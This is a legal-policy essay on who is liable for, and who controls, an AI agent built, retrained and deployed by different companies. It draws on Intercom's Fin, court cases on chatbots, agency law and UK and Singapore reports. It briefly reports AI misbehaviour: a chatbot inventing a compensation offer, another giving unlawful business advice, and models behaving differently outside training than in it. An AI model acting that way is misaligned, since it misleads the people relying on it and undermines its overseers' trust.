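# Who Owes What and Who Controls What When an AI System Is Built, Trained and Used by Different Parties

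## Who builds, trains and runs an AI system, and what are duty and control?

In law and AI governance, allocating responsibility for an AI system means deciding which people and companies must answer for what the system does. This has to be decided because a commercial AI product is rarely the work of one firm. The core of the product is a model, which is a very large mathematical function. A company sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it. This process is called training, and the company that designs the model and first trains it is the developer. Other firms then adapt the model, connect it to software and offer it to customers.

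An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, for example by looking up an order, checking it against a returns policy and issuing a refund. The word "agent" has no legal meaning here. Even one agent doing a routine job usually has more parties behind it than the three in the usual account: a developer who builds the system, a deployer who uses it in its own product or business, and a user who directs it. In that account, one or more of the three is liable when harm occurs. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, rejects the account, arguing that it no longer fits products that combine AI agents from several providers.

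### The parties behind one customer-service agent

Fin is a customer-service agent that businesses use to answer customers' questions by chat, email and telephone. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, Fin was resolving almost two million customer issues a week in March 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* reports that Intercom, the company that makes Fin, has since renamed itself Fin. Suppose an online furniture shop uses Fin to handle returns.

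The developer supplies the general model, which can read a question and write a sensible reply. Fin's core model came first from OpenAI and later from Anthropic. In March 2026 Intercom replaced it with Apex, which it made by retraining an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. According to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Intercom would not say whose model it was, citing competitive reasons, and said it plans to switch base models over time. So the furniture shop does not know who the developer is, and the developer may change.

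The trainer contributes specialised skill. Anyone who trains a model is a trainer, including the original developer, but the most important one here is Intercom, which later retrained, or fine-tuned, the downloaded model on years of customer-service records. Its method rewarded the model for really solving problems. According to VentureBeat, the training was meant to instil tone, judgement and the ability to recognise a customer who is still frustrated, among other things. Intercom also built the software around the model.

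A tool supplier provides the means to act, since a model on its own only produces text. To pay a refund, Fin has to send an instruction to payment software, which may well belong to another company. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists "tooling providers" as a separate party. This discussion paper came from a working group of lawyers, academics and company representatives convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

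The deployer, here the furniture shop, chooses to use an agent for returns, supplies the returns policy and decides which customer records the agent may open. A deployer can put much of this into a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. Fin says that in the current version of Apex, the model applies the policies the business has configured and then either answers the customer or passes the question to a human.

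The user contributes her request for a refund and the fact that the lamp arrived broken. A third party may be harmed despite contributing nothing. For example, the agent might open the wrong order and show her the home address of a man who once received a bookcase as a present from another customer. He bought nothing from the shop and has probably never heard of Intercom.

One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI is the developer, trainer and deployer when it offers its own chatbot to the public. Intercom became a trainer but is still a customer, since it uses Anthropic's models elsewhere in Fin. A single role can also be split among several firms. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, divides the supply chain into seven steps, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system. A different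 firm may carry out each step, some steps may repeat, and the firms may be in different countries. The annex to the IMDA paper instead lists nine kinds of actor, and statutes use their own divisions.

### Tasks and legal duties

"Duty" has two easily confused meanings. The duties in a job description are tasks, such as answering questions about returns. A legal duty is an obligation one person owes another, and anyone who breaches it may have to pay compensation. An AI agent has duties only in the sense of tasks.

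A dispute in Canada shows the difference. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page, linked in the reply, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

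The chatbot's task was to answer customers, but Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care that the answers were accurate. That duty arose from the relationship between a company and its customer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Retellings, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning on this point is conventional.

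How well an agent does its task doesn't determine whether its deployer has met its legal duty. If an agent gets an answer wrong even though the deployer chose, tested and monitored it with reasonable care, the deployer may not have been negligent. But if the furniture shop's policy is to refuse every refund after a week, even for faulty goods, an agent that applies the policy perfectly will put the shop in breach of British consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces that law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's, even if someone else designed or supplied the agent.

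An AI system is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, owe obligations and appear in court as a party. An AI system can do none of these things, and it has no money of its own to pay anyone. The Law Commission concludes that an injured person must find a human or a company to hold accountable, and warns of "liability gaps" in which there is none. It adds that a gap is not always a fault in the law, because plenty of harm that people do to one another creates no liability either. It raises the possibility of granting AI systems some form of legal personality, but describes that as potentially radical and doubts that the systems of 2025 were advanced enough to warrant it.

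### The right of control and factual control

Control, too, has two senses. The right of control is the legal entitlement to direct how work is done, whether or not anyone exercises it. Factual control is the practical ability to shape, watch, correct or stop the system. In a shop with human staff, the same person usually has both. A manager who is entitled to tell a clerk how to treat customers is also able to do so in practice.

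When a developer publishes its model, others may owe it duties without being under its control. According to the annex to the IMDA paper, a developer can set limits on what others may use its model for. It can enforce those limits by cutting off access if they use the model through an API, but not if they have downloaded the weights. In that case, the licence may still forbid what they are doing, and the developer may be able to sue them, but their copy will keep running on their own computers. The unnamed developer of the model underlying Apex is in this position and cannot turn Fin off, whatever the terms of its licence.

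Factual control can also be stronger than it looks to the deployer. When Intercom moved its customers to Apex, the share of issues that Fin resolved for one large gaming company rose overnight from 68% to 75%. The gaming company did not have to do anything to get this improvement, and a change for the worse could happen in the same way.

### Four grounds of liability

A contract is an agreement whose terms the courts will enforce, and companies in an AI supply chain use contracts to decide in advance who bears which losses. Under the rule of privity, a contract usually binds only the parties who made it, and only they can enforce it. The man whose address the agent disclosed therefore usually cannot enforce anything Intercom promised the furniture shop.

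A party is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and thereby causes them harm of a foreseeable kind. The duty can exist without a contract. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic British case, the maker of a bottle of ginger beer owed a duty to the woman who found a snail in it, though she had bought nothing from him. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* observes that negligence therefore often determines who is liable when no contract covers the loss.

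Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. A person injured by a defective product, for instance, has to prove the defect and the injury but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the British statute on defective products currently covers AI only where it forms part of a physical object such as a robot. A purely software agent like Fin therefore probably falls outside it.

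Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, without any fault of one's own. The standard case is an employer who must pay for an employee's carelessness. The wrongdoer must be a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, though an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. The CMA's comparison of AI agents with employees is based on the business's own obligations under consumer law and does not change this rule.

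These two readings of English law, on defective products and on vicarious liability, come from *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. They consulted a group of experts that included Whittaker. The statement does not bind any court, but judges and practitioners have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

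### Shared control and no agreement with the AI

A human clerk at the furniture shop's returns desk would have an employment contract that named the employer, described the work and gave the employer the right to issue orders. A court deciding who is responsible for the clerk's mistakes could start from that contract. Fin has no such contract. Its system prompt resembles a job description, but it is only an instruction, and nobody receiving it has agreed to it. Instead, each party in the chain has a contract with the next: perhaps a licence between the developer and Intercom, then terms of service between Intercom and the shop, then terms of sale between the shop and its customer.

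Control is divided among all of these parties. The chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, wrote in The Business Times that "each controls a slice, none controls all of it." The Moffatt case did not examine this division. Air Canada was the only company before the tribunal, it offered no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision does not mention who built or trained it. If the airline had then demanded the C$650.88 from a supplier, the ruling would have helped neither side much.

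Lawyers differ on how serious the difficulty is. The Law Commission calls the duties that each party in the supply chain owes "presently unclear", but the taskforce concludes, according to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime. They can both be right, because somebody will often be liable under existing law, especially a business that put the agent in front of its own customers. It is much less settled which of the other parties must contribute, and how much, when the developer made the model, the trainer reshaped it, the deployer gave it a job, the user gave it a request, and no agreement with the AI sets out who was in charge or what its job was.

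## Why does a contract matter when someone answers for another's work?

If the clerk at the furniture shop's returns desk carelessly drops a bookcase on a customer's foot, the customer can claim compensation from the shop, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The shop is liable because the clerk works for it, and the employment contract is usually the best evidence of that. The contract also names the employer, describes the work, entitles the employer to give orders, records that both sides agreed, and provides for ending the relationship. Fin has no such contract, and how much that matters depends on which of these functions something else can serve.

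### Consent and control in agency law

American lawyers usually take their definition of agency from the Restatement, a summary of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute. Section 1.01 of the current version, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal "manifests assent" to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act." Because the relationship is fiduciary, the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit.

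This definition requires consent but not a contract. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, says that the consent must be mutual but can be formal or informal, express or implied. A neighbour who agrees to sell your bicycle is your agent, even if she expects no pay and nobody has written anything down. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, contrasts this with a standard definition in economics, under which agency is a contract that delegates some decision-making. In law, then, the contract mainly serves as proof that two people consented and as a record of details that a court would otherwise have to reconstruct from their behaviour.

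An employee is a particular kind of agent. Under § 7.07 of the Restatement, the employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the employee's work. The employer is vicariously liable for torts, meaning civil wrongs such as negligence, that the employee commits within the scope of employment, which roughly means while doing the assigned work. An independent contractor, such as a plumber who decides for himself how to mend a pipe, is different, and the business that hires him does not ordinarily answer for his torts. To tell employees from contractors, § 220(2) of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, from 1958, lists ten factors:

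- how much control the agreement gives the employer over the details of the work
- whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in that occupation, in that locality, usually work under an employer's direction or as unsupervised specialists
- how much skill the occupation requires
- who supplies the tools and the place of work
- how long the employment lasts
- whether the employer pays by time or by the job
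- whether the work is part of the employer's regular business
- whether the two parties believe they are creating an employment relationship
- whether the principal is in business

No single factor is decisive, but the first requires the court to look at the agreement. Some of the others make little sense for Fin, which receives no wages and has no view of its employment status that a court would recognise. A court could apply the factors to Intercom instead, but Intercom is a separate business with specialist skills and its own tools. It therefore looks like an independent contractor, and the shop would not ordinarily be vicariously liable for Intercom's carelessness.

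### The contract's five functions when the worker is an AI

Setting tasks and ending the relationship carry over best to an AI because a business can do both through software. The principal's name and the right to give orders exist only in contracts between the human parties, and there is no substitute for the AI's consent.

A clerk's contract identifies the clerk's employer. Fin's system prompt can instruct the model to act for the furniture shop, and the shop's contract with Intercom can settle which of them reimburses the other, but neither binds the man whose address the agent disclosed. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, points out that the model's trainer, the company hosting it, the firm that builds software around it and the user all steer what it does. There are several competing answers to which of them the AI acts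 for.

Human agents sometimes have more than one principal too. Under the American Law Institute's § 3.16, two principals can appoint one agent jointly, and under § 3.15 an agent can appoint a subagent but must answer to the principal for what the subagent does. Both rules require an appointment that somebody accepts. *Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the idea that an AI could be the subagent of the company that provides it. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal, and an AI has nothing to pay with. A subagent must also put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it, but developers' instructions to an AI override users' instructions for safety reasons. The paper concludes that only the provider could plausibly be the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

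Tasks are easier to restrict. Under § 2.01, a human agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. A court can ask what a reasonable clerk would have understood by "be generous with refunds." It has no established way of asking that about Fin, but the shop can restrict Fin more directly than it can restrict a clerk. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, emphasise the APIs through which an AI agent has to act. Suppose the shop's payment software rejects any refund above £200. A clerk who knows the limit might still find a way to exceed it, but Fin cannot pay out more through that software as long as the check works. Desai and Riedl argue that engineering of this kind may restrain an AI agent more strongly than the law restrains a human one. However, it restrains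 only what somebody thought to check, so a £150 refund to the wrong person would still go through.

The right to give orders is harder to replace. Under § 8.09, an agent has a duty to follow the principal's lawful instructions, and a clerk who ignores them breaks a promise. Fin has no duty to obey anyone. If it fails to follow an instruction, the shop can rewrite the system prompt or complain to Intercom, which may have promised that the product would work. So the shop has factual control over Fin, but any legal rights it has are against Intercom.

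Employers also back up their orders with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual remedies for an unreliable agent, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Desai and Riedl are less worried about losing incentives because they think software needs good engineering rather than rewards and penalties. Their view is reasonable for the refund limit. Kolt's concern is stronger where the shop wants Fin to use judgement, because the shop would have to review thousands of conversations to find out whether Fin was using it well.

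The shop consents to the arrangement by switching Fin on, but Fin cannot consent because it is not a legal person. Even if Fin replied that it accepted, the reply would have no legal effect. Without consent, Fin also does not take on an agent's duties of loyalty. A clerk who sells the customer list to a rival shop breaches a duty under § 8.05 not to use confidential information for someone else's purposes, and the shop can sue him. If Fin sends out the list, the shop has to find a company that broke a promise or was careless. *Agents Aren’t Agents* makes the general point that a developer can program an AI to act dutifully, but the programming does not create a legal duty.

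Ending the relationship is mostly simple. Under § 3.10, either side can end a human agent's authority by telling the other, whatever their contract says, although the one who does so may owe damages for breaking the contract. Fin cannot resign, but the shop can disconnect it immediately. Authority that ends automatically is harder to deal with. According to the American Law Institute, an agent's authority also ends if the principal is a company that ceases to exist, or if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want the work done. A clerk who finds the shop boarded up stops giving refunds, but an AI agent with working access to the payment account may keep giving them until somebody disconnects it. In the meantime, customers may reasonably believe that it still has the shop's authority, and under § 3.11 this apparent authority can outlast the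 agent's actual authority.

### Can anyone be vicariously liable for an AI?

Under the Restatement's official commentary from 2006, software cannot be a principal or an agent. Comment e to § 1.04, the section that defines a "person", classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them," along with inanimate objects and animals. Powell recounts that the notes to the comment cite a case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute.

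The comment describes only how things stand "at present", and Powell, who wrote his article as a law student at Duke University, relies heavily on those two words. He argues that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed rules, whereas newer systems can respond to situations nobody anticipated, and that the law should recognise these newer systems as persons. If it will not, he suggests a workaround devised by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which someone sets up a limited liability company, puts an AI system in control of it and leaves it with no human members. The company is a legal person, so it can consent to an agency agreement. Powell concedes that legislatures could easily amend their company statutes to block this. The workaround would also do little for an injured customer unless someone put money into the company.

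If an AI is only an instrument, its user is liable for using it carelessly. When everybody has taken reasonable care and the AI still does damage, the victim may get nothing. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, wants to change that result without making the AI a person. She agrees that AI systems are instruments, but argues that courts should treat them by analogy as agents whose human principal is strictly liable. She relies on respondeat superior, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Lior calls the AI "judgment-proof", meaning that it is pointless to sue because it has no money. Courts already deal with employees who can't pay damages by making the employer pay, and she wants them to do the same with an AI's principal. The principal, unlike the victim, can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI.

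Lior proposes only an analogy, so the AI's inability to consent need not defeat her argument. Courts would hold the principal liable whether or not anyone had agreed to anything. Section 2.05 of the American Law Institute's text offers some support for this. Someone who carelessly lets others believe that a transaction is on his behalf can be liable to a person who relies on that belief, even if he never appointed an agent. But that rule protects people who were misled, and Lior needs one that also protects a pedestrian who has never heard of the AI's owner. She acknowledges that choosing an analogy is a policy decision and does not follow from how closely two things resemble each other. If so, the case for strict liability rests on her arguments about precautions and insurance, and calling the AI an "agent" adds little to them.

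Desai and Riedl object to applying agency law directly, because AI agents are fundamentally software and rules for humans are a poor way to manage it. They also worry that the comparison helps people who want to claim that software has achieved general intelligence or consciousness. They would instead use agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave computer scientists to find the means. They find that computer science has methods for limiting an agent's authority but lacks an account of loyalty and conflicts of interest. Their argument is mainly about preventing harm, so Lior could accept nearly all of it and still ask who pays when prevention fails.

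Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raises a difficulty within vicarious liability that he calls the baseline problem. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. When the alleged wrong is negligence, a court compares the employee's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position. It is unclear what a court should compare an AI with. Suppose that a careful clerk sends one refund in 500 to the wrong account and Fin sends one in 10,000. Fin is more careful than the clerk by that measure, but its rare mistakes may be ones that no clerk would make, such as paying a person whose name appeared in a delivery note. If the court compares Fin with other AI systems, the standard will change with every new release, and the court will need evidence about products it has never seen. If every mistake counts as negligence,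 the employer of an AI bears a much heavier liability than the employer of a human.

An employer does not pay for an employee's blameless accidents. If Lior replied that she wants strict liability anyway and so does not need a baseline, the liability would therefore no longer be vicarious in the ordinary sense.

Ramakrishnan would rather ask whether the company that developed and released the model was negligent. He thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better than strict liability does, partly because it takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. To make it work, he wants courts to extend it in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly falls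 short of the safety people are entitled to expect, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This still requires judging the AI's behaviour, but only in cases so flagrant that the choice of baseline hardly matters. Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation before release, because he does not think liability is sufficient when the prospect of being sued may discourage developers from investigating what their models can do.

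### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

In its July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce agrees with the critics of vicarious liability, at least about English law as it stands. It rules out vicarious liability for an AI but finds other ways to hold a human or a company liable. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

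The taskforce says people become liable either because they took on a responsibility voluntarily, usually in a contract, or because the law imposes one, usually through negligence. It has in mind contracts between the companies in the supply chain, and Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that AI as a subject matter "poses no special difficulty" for contract law. Those companies can shift much of the loss through their agreements with one another and their terms of service with users.

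Without a contract, a duty of care is easier to establish near the point of use. In an example from the taskforce, cited in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a radiologist owes the patient a duty whether or not she uses AI to read the scan. The developer of a specialised scan-reading tool may also owe one if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous system without suitable safeguards could be liable for creating a "source of danger", but the taskforce expects such cases to be rare.

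The taskforce concludes that a developer that issues updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care than one that does nothing. A&O Shearman recognises that this creates a perverse incentive not to update, but doubts that it will have much effect, because a developer that withholds a needed update makes harm more likely and may breach a duty it turns out to owe anyway.

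The final version of the statement adds an analysis of non-delegable duties, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists among the main changes from the draft. A person who owes such a duty can have others perform it but remains responsible for its performance. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. A&O Shearman describes the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool injures a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took every reasonable step, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

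For the patient, a non-delegable duty works much like vicarious liability. It also avoids the baseline problem, because the duty is the trust's own and nobody has to decide whether the tool was negligent. But non-delegable duties exist only in certain relationships. The furniture shop probably owes no such duty to the man whose address its agent gave away, so he would have to prove that someone was careless.

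It may also be hard to prove that the carelessness caused the harm, because nobody may be able to reconstruct why an AI produced a particular output. The taskforce thinks courts can cope, because they can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and where several breaches combined to cause one injury, it may be enough that the defendant's breach contributed materially to it. Damages may be reduced if the victim was partly to blame. Mishcon de Reya repeats the example of someone who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists.

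The statement is least settled on highly autonomous systems. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce acknowledged courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the existing law. Both can be true, because a claimant naturally turns to the developer when no human was supervising, but negligence is also hardest to establish when an AI agent does something nobody foresaw.

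### Chatbots in court in Canada, Germany and China

Companies have already tried to use a chatbot's lack of legal status, or their own distance from it, as a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity and held that it was part of the airline's website. The tribunal therefore did not need agency law and applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, under which the claimant must show a duty of care, an inaccurate statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Moffatt succeeded on all of these because the airline had not taken reasonable care and a customer had no reason to know that one part of its website was less reliable than another.

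Air Canada's contract with its passenger might have helped the airline. Air Canada said that the terms of its tariff protected it, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. The tribunal said very little about what reasonable care would have involved, and it did not discuss how the airline had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot gave wrong answers.

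The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result in a case that DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes. Two doctors run a cosmetic-treatment company. According to a consumer organisation, the chatbot on the company's website wrongly described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible for its statements, whatever data had gone into it. It prohibited the false claims but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots say. That is a fair reading of the results, although the Canadian tribunal did find carelessness.

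The Hangzhou Internet Court, in China, reached the opposite conclusion in a case described in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the newspaper 浙江法治报 whose title calls the case China's first suit over an AI "hallucination". In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if that was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, it replied that it had made a mistake and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, seeking 9,999 yuan.

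The court held that the offer bound nobody. It gave four reasons:

- An AI is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the chatbot as a tool to set or communicate any such offer.
- Ordinary social understanding and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated.

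Liang's claim for the misleading information failed as well. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that Chinese law does not require providers to guarantee accurate answers. They must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong and use the industry's standard techniques to improve accuracy, and this company had done both. Liang also had not proved any loss, and neither side appealed.

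None of these courts treated the chatbot as a separate party, yet Moffatt won and Liang lost because the companies had led people to expect different things. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares. Liang's chatbot responded on almost any subject, carried warnings, and made up an offer on a subject its provider had never assigned to it. American agency law would probably lead to the same result on the offer, since under § 2.03 a belief that someone has authority must be traceable to the principal's own words or conduct, and Liang's belief came from the chatbot. The taskforce took a similar view. According to A&O Shearman's summary of its statement, a court is likely to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents it as speaking with the business's authority, and is less likely to do so where the provider labels the output as AI-generated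 and disclaims any review.

Fin at the furniture shop is much more like Air Canada's chatbot. The shop gave Fin a returns policy to communicate, so even the Hangzhou court's second reason might not protect the shop if Fin misstated that policy. That reason could more plausibly protect the shop if Fin spontaneously offered £10,000 for a broken lamp.

### Filling the gaps in an incomplete contract

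A contract with the AI, if one were possible, would not settle everything. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, pointed out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that human contracts are always incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones is expensive, and some things that matter are impossible to prove in court. The instructions and rewards that developers give an AI are incomplete for much the same reasons.

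Their example is a robot whose designers reward it for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot takes the shortest path and knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer would object, other people would think badly of her, and a court would read into her contract a term requiring reasonable care of the employer's property.

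Agency law has many such gap-fillers. The American Law Institute defines an agent's authority by what the agent reasonably understood, and says it ends when the agent should realise that the principal has changed his mind. Under both rules, the agent must work out what nobody said. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that law and computer science both recognise the problem of incomplete instructions and have well-developed ways of getting an agent to do what the principal wants and no more. In computer science, the main approach is value alignment, which means training a model to behave in line with human values and intentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go further and argue that an AI needs something like the worker's ability to predict what her community would approve of or punish.

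An AI could also stop and ask when the returns policy does not cover a case, as a sensible clerk would. Desai and Riedl propose that AI agents explain themselves in ways that let users prevent mistakes as well as correct them. This helps with a large or unusual refund. It is less useful if a human has to approve each of thousands of requests a day, since the shop bought the agent to avoid that work.

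A human worker knows from shared norms that she should walk around the vase. If she doesn't, a court can use the same norms to decide that she was at fault and that her employer must pay. Training can teach an AI to avoid vases, so that it breaks fewer of them, but it doesn't determine who pays for the ones it breaks. That depends on negligence law, statutes or contracts between companies. The companies that shape an AI's behavior may also be different from the one that has to answer for it. At the furniture shop, the original developer and Intercom largely determine how Fin behaves when its instructions don't cover a situation, but a customer who gets a wrong answer will probably sue the shop.

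## What can each party actually control?

At the furniture shop, the original developer, Intercom, the payment supplier, the shop and the customer all influence what Fin does, but by different means. A party may have complete command of one of these means and no access to the rest. The working group behind the IMDA paper drew up a table of who controls what, as a starting guide and not as its final position. In shortened form:

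| Party | Within its control | Outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model design, training data, safety tests, built-in guardrails, permitted uses | How others retrain, prompt and use the model |
| Tool supplier | How the tool works, who may use it and how often | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| Platform provider, which offers a place to build agents | Terms of use, the models and applications it hosts, security | What agents its customers build and how people use them |
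| Orchestration provider, which makes software that coordinates an agent's steps | Default routing of tasks, default guardrails | The steps, tools and data sources that customers choose |
| Orchestration operator, which runs that software from day to day | Workflow settings, approval thresholds, monitoring, pausing | The behaviour of the underlying model |
| System provider, which builds an agent and sells it | The agent's design, extra instructions, choice of tools, features for human approval | How far the deployer relies on the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data |
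| Deployer | Permissions, choice of task, extra instructions, human oversight | Design flaws, failures of other companies' tools |
| User | Requests, reliance on the answers, any approvals assigned to her | Design flaws, failures of other companies' tools |
| Third party | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Everything the other parties decide |

Intercom is the system provider in this scheme, and it probably operates the orchestration software too. The table has no row for a company that retrains somebody else's model, and it lists retraining only as something the original developer can't control. This is a serious omission because Intercom's retraining did a lot to shape Fin. The working group also noted that a deployer's control depends on what it bought. A bank that commissions its own agent can influence the design, whereas the furniture shop, which bought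 a standard product, can only adjust the settings provided.

### Training and retraining

Only the developer controls the initial training. It chooses the data, the structure of the model and the feedback that rewards some responses over others. These choices have wider effects than any later ones, because everyone downstream starts from the resulting model. The developer also tests the model for dangerous behaviour and trains it to refuse certain requests.

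Training, though, gives a model tendencies, and nobody writes its individual answers. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for people starting or running a business. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* recounts that it told owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips and could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had programmed those answers. A model may also not behave as its developer intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches behaviour the developer did not want. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new setting.

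The developer also knows little about where its model will end up. Other companies add memory, tools and access to business records, and IMDA points out that the developer will not have tested how these parts work together. The working group therefore suggested a spectrum, with developers guarding against general risks and deployers guarding against the risks of their own use.

A later company that retrains a model gains much of the developer's power, because retraining changes the weights, which instructions can't do. It can also weaken the original safeguards, deliberately or by accident. But it can't easily find out what the model already contains, because the training data can't be read from the weights. Intercom's model may therefore have inherited habits that show up only in conversations unlike the ones Intercom trained it on.

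Retraining also shifts legal duties under some statutes, but the practical power comes from access to the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers retraining as a service can refuse customers or data, but it loses that choice once it publishes the weights.

### Instructions and permissions

A system prompt is the easiest way to control the model. The shop can rewrite its part in minutes to change the returns policy, the tone or the subjects Fin may discuss, and Intercom can add its own instructions. A system prompt can't give the model a skill it lacks, and because it's only text, it works only as well as the model follows it.

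A deployer also cannot always be sure that its own instructions are the highest ones in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, OpenAI may insert messages to steer a model that a deployer is using. The deployer may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. The user may not know about the deployer's messages or OpenAI's.

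Tools and permissions work from outside the model. The tool supplier decides what its software can do and who may use it, and the deployer or system provider decides whether the agent may read, change or delete particular records. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, granting no more access than a job needs. If Fin can open only the order of the customer it is talking to, it cannot reveal the address of the man who received the bookcase, even if it misunderstands the conversation. Such a restriction is far more dependable than an instruction in the system prompt to respect privacy.

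Permissions are crude, however. The payment company does not know why a request was made, so it cannot catch a small refund to the wrong person. Removing permissions limits both the damage an agent can do and the work it can do.

The furniture shop's customer controls little beyond what she asks and what she does with the answer. She did not choose Fin and cannot see its settings. She has more control if she runs her own agent. OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a person's files, messages and other software, has broad access to the user's device by default. Someone who installs it is both user and deployer, and she decides its permissions even if she just keeps the defaults.

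### Monitoring, approval and shutdown

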